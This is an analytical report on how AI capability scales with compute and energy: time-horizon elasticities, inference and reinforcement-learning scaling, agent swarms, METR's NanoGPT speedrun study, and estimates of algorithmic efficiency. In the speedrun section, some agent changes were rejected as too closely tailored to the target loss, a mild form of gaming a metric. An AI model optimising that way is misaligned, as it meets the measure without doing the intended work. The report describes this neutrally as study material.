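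Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor doesn't always represent the same progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate the shape of the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AIs. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that the relation could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks.

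These objections are reasons not to equate the time horizon with intelligence. But the time horizon has a true zero and is measured in working time, which employers pay for, so we can ask whether ten times the compute lets a model do tasks ten times as long.

### How the time horizon depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the chain in the first section, with the time horizon as the measure of capability:

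**time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)**

If e is the elasticity of F, then

**growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

The second equation follows from the first by calculus, with each growth rate expressed as the yearly change in a logarithm. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so progress depends on experimental compute:

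**yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × experimental compute^λ**

A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. Dividing both sides by efficiency gives its growth rate, which is proportional to experimental compute^λ ÷ efficiency^β. That rate can hold steady only if efficiency grows λ ÷ β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate as each other, the result is

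**growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute**

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if e was constant too, which makes F a power law.

They tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the models differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated horizons for the others from benchmark scores. That gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. On logarithmic axes, lines with a single shared slope accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variation within the groups.

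The largest models fell somewhat below the lines. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and text. With that adjustment, the shared slope accounted for 94.9 per cent of the variation. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted better, at 97.2 per cent, so the elasticity may be falling.

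Their estimate of e is 0.454, so with the same algorithms, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If the 100-megawatt run produced a model with a ten-hour horizon, the gigawatt run would produce one with a horizon of about 28 hours. If the relation were proportional, it would be 100 hours. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute, and making it ten times as long takes about 160 times as much.

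Using the capability scale, we can make a second estimate of the elasticity by multiplying Ho and colleagues' k of 0.168 by the 3.69 in their conversion formula. This gives 0.62, with a range of 0.44 to 0.74, all well below one. The two estimates aren't independent, since both use Llama 3.1, and the gigawatt run would be far larger than any model in either sample.

### Why the historical trend looks steeper

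Whitfill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's total research compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2019. Newer models also had better algorithms, so reading the matching rates as proportional scaling would credit compute with gains that came partly from algorithms. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, found the same problem in a simple plot of METR's horizons against training compute. Qwen2 72B and GPT-3.5 used about the same compute, but Qwen2 had a much longer horizon. Across all the models, release date predicted the horizon better than compute did.

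The last equation accounts for most of the difference. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 gives 0.89, which is close to the proportional relation on the chart.

| Estimate | Do algorithms improve too? | Elasticity | Horizon after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, within model families | No | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
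| Ho and colleagues, converted to time horizons | No | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Forum post, four GPT models | Yes | 0.51 | 3.2 times |
| Forum post, all models | Yes | 0.69 | 5 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, long-run growth | Yes | 0.89 | 7.7 times |

The forum post's figures for GPT models come from only four data points, which may be why they are lower than one of the estimates that hold algorithms fixed.

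The steeper figure applies to a developer who uses ten times the power for both experiments and training, and who waits for the experiments to produce better algorithms. In the running example the algorithms don't change, so the relevant elasticity is about 0.45 to 0.6.

### If compute growth slows

According to the equation for long-run growth, if compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon, because developers have less compute for both training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

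Longer horizons and higher reliability mean longer delays, since more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the elasticity is falling, as the flattening suggests, the forecast delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The forecast assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development by doing research. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45 per cent, instead of 50.

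Progress is already ahead of the projected dates. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, about four times a working week. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of a week and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI models will reach a month around the middle of 2027. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four, which the model can explain only if compute growth sped up by a similar factor or new training methods changed the relation between compute and horizons. *METR Time Horizons* favours the second explanation. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with answers that a program can check, and the post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their compute. The figures for November 2026 don't yet show a slowdown. Slower compute growth could still delay progress by the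 proportion Whitfill and colleagues calculate, but the delay would begin at a much higher level of capability.

### Small gains in reliability

A modest improvement in a model can lengthen the tasks it completes by a large factor because long tasks have many steps. Lewis uses this argument to explain why METR's longer tasks separate good models from slightly better ones so sharply. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, then

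**chance of success = pⁿ**

The number of steps at which this chance falls to 50 per cent is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate. A model that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent the number rises to 138, and at 0.1 per cent to 693. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes the task a model has an even chance of completing ten times as long, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a benchmark of single steps.

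In this model, the time horizon is proportional to compute only if ten times the compute eliminates 90 per cent of the errors. With an elasticity of 0.454, it eliminates 65 per cent. An error rate of 1 per cent would then fall to 0.35 per cent, and the AI system could complete 197 steps instead of 69. The scaling laws for loss don't predict the 65 per cent reduction. If errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss, by about a third, the time horizon would become 1.5 times as long instead of 2.8 times.

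Real failures are less random than the formula assumes. If a model failed only because it slipped now and then, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at nearly every task close to its time horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all the AIs. In 83 per cent of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts had been independent. Many failures therefore come from something the model can't do at all, and a lower rate of slips wouldn't fix them. An AI that checks its work can also recover from a mistake, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula explains how the horizon can multiply while accuracy per step barely changes,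 but researchers have to measure how much compute that takes.

### The value of more capability

Altman's "super-exponential" claim means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the last. If each step is a tenfold increase in compute with fixed algorithms, the time horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of 2.8 to 4.2 per step. Value would have to grow faster than the horizon to grow in proportion to compute. With an elasticity of 0.454, value would have to increase 4.6-fold each time the horizon doubled.

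There is little evidence of such a steep relation. METR cautions that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures are more complicated and take people longer to fix. Lewis notes that as horizons went from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20 per cent loss to a gain of about 20 per cent, with many caveats. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming task didn't predict whether a model could do it.

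Value can also jump at a threshold. Some work is worth automating only when the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, so improving from 90 to 97 per cent adds almost no value, but improving from 97 to 98 per cent adds a great deal. Lewis observes that in scientific discovery even a low success rate might be transformative, and raising it further could matter less. In both cases, value rises very steeply over some range of success rates, but not indefinitely.

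Revenue offers a rough test. OpenAI's revenue, given in the first section, multiplied by 3 from 2023 to 2024 and by about 3.3 the year after. If capability rose by 0.55 units each year, revenue multiplied by about 7 per unit of capability in the first year and 9 in the second. That would be slightly faster than exponential, but two years of data are too few to settle the matter, and the difference disappears if capability rose faster after April 2024, as Ho and colleagues' data suggest. Even if better models caused all of the growth, ten times the compute with fixed algorithms would add only 0.39 units of capability. At these rates, that would slightly more than double revenue per copy of the model.

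## Energy spent when a model runs

After training, a developer can spend more energy on a model by letting each copy work longer on its task or by running more copies. Both take more power. If tasks arrive at the same rate but each takes ten times as long, ten times as many copies have to run at once. With the same model and chips, ten times the power produces about ten times as many tokens either way. How much the extra tokens help depends on the task.

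### Energy per request

Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. (One watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) AI agents, which plan and use software tools over several steps, need much more. The table adds figures from Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on Google, Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

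| Request | Watt-hours | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median text request to Gemini | 0.24 | Google, 2025 |
| Typical ChatGPT request | 0.3 | Epoch AI |
| Standard request to an agent | 1.1 (GPUs only) | IEA, 2026 |
| Request with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| Request with 75,000 words of input | 40 | Epoch AI |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 (GPUs only) | IEA, 2026 |

If GPUs use 41 per cent of a site's power, as in the earlier example, the two kinds of agent request take about 2.7 and 120 watt-hours from the grid. Ritchie notes that the IEA's agents make only four to six calls to the model in sequence, so a task that would take a person a day probably uses far more energy than either.

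Very long tasks can also use more energy per token. In Epoch AI's estimates, ten times as much input takes 16 times the energy, because the model compares each token with the ones before it.

These figures go out of date quickly. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. But people are also giving AI more tasks, and more energy-intensive ones, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much power by 2030.

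### Letting one copy work longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can build on a partial result, detect a mistake or try another method. Developers train models to do this through reinforcement learning.

In 2024, OpenAI published the first well-known curves of accuracy against inference compute, for its reasoning model o1. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 20 to 80 per cent as inference compute grew 100-fold. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found almost the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles. On these tests, using ten times as many tokens adds about 30 percentage points to accuracy. Other combinations of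 model and benchmark level off below 80 per cent or have a shallower slope.

The straight line is probably the middle of an S-curve like those in the previous section. Its slope implies that using ten times as many tokens multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent, but a further tenfold increase would raise it only to 94 per cent.

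Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving once their chains of thought reached about the longest length they had produced in training. A model that had produced at most 100,000 tokens in training would not have benefited from using a million. Some newer models keep improving well past that point. Tillman expects the improvement to continue furthest in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily detect that it is making progress.

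Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this account. Until late 2025, most models levelled off early on hacking tasks because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since then can make use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. In a later study, AISI varied the budget and concluded that a model's capability is a curve across budgets rather than a single score. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the study covered seven benchmarks, that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 per cent, and that newer models gained the most.

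The study also found that models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing this with the gains from thinking longer. Because people also need more time for bigger jobs, Redwood Research suggests measuring an AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a model completes a task ten times as long with ten times the tokens, that fraction stays the same, and the model is doing more work at the same efficiency. Task length can then grow in proportion to energy, as long as the model can do the longer task.

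### Many attempts and a checker

A developer can also spend the tokens on repeated sampling, keeping an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

**chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent with ten attempts, 63 per cent with 100, and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts while it is low, then more slowly as it rises.

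Repeated attempts at a task by the same model tend to succeed or fail together. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, it would complete about half of all the tasks on a single attempt. Several attempts per task, with a perfect checker to pick out any success, would raise that to only about two thirds, unless a much larger number of attempts produced rare successes on the tasks it had always failed.

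An imperfect checker also limits the benefit of more attempts. Suppose a model is right 1 per cent of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't change that share. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, but this works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

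Software tests and computer-checked proofs are good ways to check a model's answers, but much other work has no good check. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted an essay arguing that extra inference should help with coding and mathematics but do little for translation into a language the model barely knows. Someone who doesn't know an idiom can't work out its meaning by thinking for longer.

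### Returns to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1 announcement included a second curve, which plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning. This compute is used during training, but it largely determines how well a model uses its tokens when it runs. A 100-fold increase raised accuracy on AIME from about 33 to 66 per cent, half the slope of the inference curve. Ord calculates that, at these rates, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute or 100 times as much inference compute.

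A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, supports this estimate. Accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as the amount of reinforcement learning grew roughly 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o3, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed only a third as many tokens to match it. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. This fits another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though OpenAI hasn't published the amount.

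The returns are poor partly because reinforcement learning provides little information. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but a model practising on a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as learning to predict text.

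Developers at first used so little reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase added little to total training compute. In Ord's illustration, the total might rise from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training alone. A chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025, with Grok 4, reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten.

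Ord wrote in November 2025 that one or two more cheap increases might remain. He expected most later gains from reasoning to come from using more tokens, which raises the cost of every request. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so the higher cost per request may not last. Comparing slopes on one benchmark also leaves out that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any number of tokens.

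The rapid growth of time horizons in 2026 doesn't settle the disagreement, since better reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought could both have contributed.

### Training more or thinking longer

Ord cites two older estimates of how training and inference compute trade off, one by Andy Jones from 2021, based on board games, and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson from 2023. In both, matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes roughly 1,000 times the inference compute, so ten times the inference compute is worth about 4.6 times the training compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's more recent estimate, described in the first section, is that ten times the inference compute would be worth about ten times the training compute.

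If we combine these figures with the elasticities of 0.45 to 0.62 for time horizons, ten times the inference compute per task would make a model's time horizon about 2 to 4 times as long. This assumes that the trade-off applies to METR's tasks and that the model could still benefit from using more tokens.

The trade-off also affects where a developer should spend energy. By the older estimates, a developer can get the same improvement from 4.6 times the training compute or from ten times the inference compute. More training would make the model about 2.1 times as large under the Chinchilla rule, so each token would also take 2.1 times the energy. If T is the energy for the original training and I is the energy the model would use over its lifetime, then

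**extra energy from more training = 3.6 × T + 1.1 × I**

**extra energy from longer thinking = 9 × I**

More training uses less energy than longer thinking if I is more than about half of T. For widely used models, I is probably well above that level. Our World in Data cites an estimate that training Grok 4 took 0.31 terawatt-hours, compared with about 155 terawatt-hours for all AI in 2025, and concludes that inference probably accounts for most of AI's energy use. Longer thinking makes more sense for a few hard problems, or when the developer can't wait for a new model.

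For reinforcement learning, Ord multiplies the exchange rates and finds that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, roughly one GPT generation, corresponds to a million times as much reinforcement learning. A million runs the size of Grok 4's would use about ten years of the world's electricity at the 2025 rate, though Ord puts it at five. The figure shows how steep the measured relation is, but it extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that methods don't improve.

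### Running more copies

If the tasks are separate, ten copies do ten times as much work as one. When the copies share a project, some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for ordinary computers, gives the greatest possible gain in speed. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest perfectly, then

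**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, and ten of those hours are work that must be done in sequence. Ten copies of the agent would finish in 19 hours, with ten for the sequential work and nine for the rest. A hundred copies would finish in 10.9 hours, and adding more could not bring the time below ten hours.

| Copies | Speed-up, 1% in sequence | Speed-up, 10% in sequence | Speed-up, 50% in sequence |
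|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

This limits how soon a project finishes but doesn't reduce how much work the site can do. The project still takes 100 agent-hours, and idle copies can work on something else.

Real projects rarely divide into one sequential part and one parallel part. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates them as networks of steps, where each step can start only after the ones it depends on are finished. A coordinator assigns new agents to steps that are ready. Each run is scored by the share of steps completed and by the value of the best completed step. The distinction matters in research, where many completed experiments may be worth less than one good result.

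Agents that work together also duplicate one another's work and spend tokens on coordination. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes Ord's analysis of swarms, which are groups of agents working on the same task. Ten times as many agents achieved only as much as one agent with three to five times the tokens. A swarm of four needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, but could finish in half the time. Economists find similar losses in large teams of people.

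Swarms are still useful when speed matters or the work is too large for one agent to track. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that an Anthropic research product uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. According to Doubleword's *Agent swarm*, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct a swarm, which answered 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on a test of difficult web searches. That gain came partly from the training, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding agents alone.

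In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that very large swarms will greatly increase what AI can do. If Ord's rate held for a million agents, they would perform about as well as one agent given roughly 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. That gain would be large, but it would take an enormous amount of energy and help only on tasks where one agent could use that many tokens.

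### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR published a more direct test of what agents achieve as they spend more. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, this measure accounts for partial progress and the cost of the agent's experiments.

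METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text using eight H100s, but can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

METR estimated that making training 1 per cent faster took about $2,500 of human work. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1 per cent, which METR raised to 16 because the model tended to guess too low. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400,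 which METR rounded to $2,500.

As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the cost of further progress stayed about the same, so the progress made by human contributors over that range was roughly proportional to spending. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The cost figure leaves out earlier research that contributors drew on and much of their background thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours.

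Six AI models each started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. They could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for experiments. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs, so spending is a fair proxy for energy. At 1,500 watts per chip, running all 32 for five days would use about 5.8 megawatt-hours, not counting the energy used by the AI models themselves.

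GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents' imperfect checks had let them keep solutions that were only fast by luck. The other four agents had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best final solutions came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and made training about 1.5 and 1 per cent faster, respectively. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained 4 per cent.

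METR also calculated the horizons for cheaper and more expensive human labour. Each result gives a point on the agent's curve, because the percentage speed-up at the horizon equals the budget divided by the cost of human labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Implied speed-up | GPT-5.5 horizon | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
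| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Up to two or three thousand dollars, each 1% increase in spending raised the agents' progress by about 0.7%. After that the curves were almost flat, and GPT-5.5 gained only 0.02 percentage points from four times the spending. The $14,400 horizon is beyond the $10,000 budget, so it depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more.

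Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it again won't double the gain. METR compares research to picking apples. Agents can reach only the low branches and find little left to pick on another run, while people work more slowly but can reach higher branches.

The agents' attempts fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them with small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two best agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. Some rejected changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss, were too closely tailored to the target.

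METR thinks its setup wasted experiments and that a better one would lower the cost without raising the maximum gain much. Record 78 already included some improvements made by AI, which may have left fewer for the agents to find. The study didn't test people and agents working together. It covers one small optimisation problem, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Ten times the power for a finished model

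Suppose the developer from the running example uses its site only to run a finished model and raises the power from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt. The table applies the relations above to five ways of using the extra power.

| Use of the power | At 100 megawatts | At 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent requests with reasoning, per hour | 820,000 | 8.2 million |
| Accuracy if each copy thinks ten times longer | 50% | 80% |
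| Accuracy if a swarm of ten replaces each copy | 50% | 66–72% |
| Chance of success with 10 attempts, then 100, at 1% each | 10% | 63% |
| Time for the 100-hour project with 10 copies, then 100 | 19 hours | 11 hours |

The accuracy rows assume a benchmark with the slope Ord found for AIME, and the row for repeated attempts assumes independent attempts and a perfect checker. Only the number of separate requests is proportional to power in every case. A developer can therefore use the whole gigawatt without diminishing returns on a long queue of ordinary tasks, but not on a single hard problem.

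## Getting more capability from the same energy

A developer with a fixed power supply can train better models by changing how it trains them. A method that doubles algorithmic efficiency halves the training energy needed for a given capability on the same chips. Developers have saved energy this way by improving the model's architecture (how its parts connect), the optimiser, the training text, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. They also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

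Nobody knows how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving. Plausible estimates range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Over five years, the low estimate would give a 32-fold saving and the high estimate a saving of about 300-million-fold.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency in two main ways. They can choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and see how quickly that amount falls. Or they can fit a formula relating capability to compute and release date across many models.

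Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text) halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated efficiency growth from time horizons. They divided the growth rate of horizons by their elasticity to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of training compute. This left efficiency growth of about 3.5-fold a year, which includes some gains from post-training.

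Anson Ho reviews these and later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is about tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted formula | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2–400 |
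| Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |

The last range is an 80 per cent interval. The others are 95 per cent intervals or the spread between individual results.

Ho and colleagues also found that capability at a fixed training budget rose by about 0.4 units a year. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, so each year's rise again matches about a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The highest estimates come from comparing individual models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several capability levels. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average across levels, and the median was 16-fold. With so few models, one pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth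 of the training compute. If that rate held every month, progress would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

Fitted formulas avoid such accidents but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Developers with more compute may also have better methods, so estimates from the formula can mix up the effects of compute and methods.

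The estimates also differ in whether they cover training models or running them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running models and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, better algorithms accounted for a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating this figure as confirmation of the similar ones for training, and attributes most of the threefold fall to distillation.

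### Better text, post-training and distillation

If training became ten times more efficient every year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho doubts that differences in their design can explain a gain that large. Better training data could explain part of it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training small models with different combinations of old and new methods and old and new text. The methods ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025. The text ranged from a small collection of web pages linked from Reddit to a much larger one that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer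 methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying these factors gives a 44-fold gain, but the measured combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han think much of the work on architectures and optimisers instead helped by making very large training runs possible. For example, a method that keeps a trillion-parameter model stable saves nothing in a small experiment.

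Filtering may also matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering would leave it with too little training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

Post-training has probably contributed more since 2024. One estimate in Ho's review is that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. But these models write far more tokens per answer, so running them uses some of the energy saved in training. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that even reinforcement learning owes much of its success to data, because it works only when a model can already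 solve some of the practice problems.

Distillation can make a model seem to have needed much less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger model it learned from, using 3 per cent of that model's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though the larger model had to be trained first. Distillation therefore lowers the energy needed to reproduce a known capability but doesn't, by itself, give the leading developer a more capable model for the same energy.

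### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Another explanation for rapid progress is that some methods save more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, in which they swapped out one component of a model at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers in a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) architecture, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying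 the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

They then included improvements they hadn't tested. Other studies suggest gains of about twofold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to threefold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. These raise the total gain to about 76-fold, which is almost 300 times smaller than the estimate.

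Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they compared architectures at different sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate for each architecture, and fitted the reducible loss to a power law in compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed it.

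We can use the exponents to work out how the Transformer's advantage grows. If an LSTM reaches some loss with compute C, the Transformer needs an amount proportional to C raised to the power 0.067 ÷ 0.093, or 0.72. The saving is therefore

**compute saved by the Transformer ∝ C^0.28**

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 1.9. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The advantage was about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2017.

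Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text also saves more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from the Chinchilla formula rather than testing it. The table shows their reconstruction for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 times |
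| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance | 3.7 times |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times |
| **Total** | **About 3,360 times** |

The first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Better data and many small improvements might fill the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

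The exact total is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating over four or five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. More careful tuning might also have given the LSTM a better exponent. In all these variations, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

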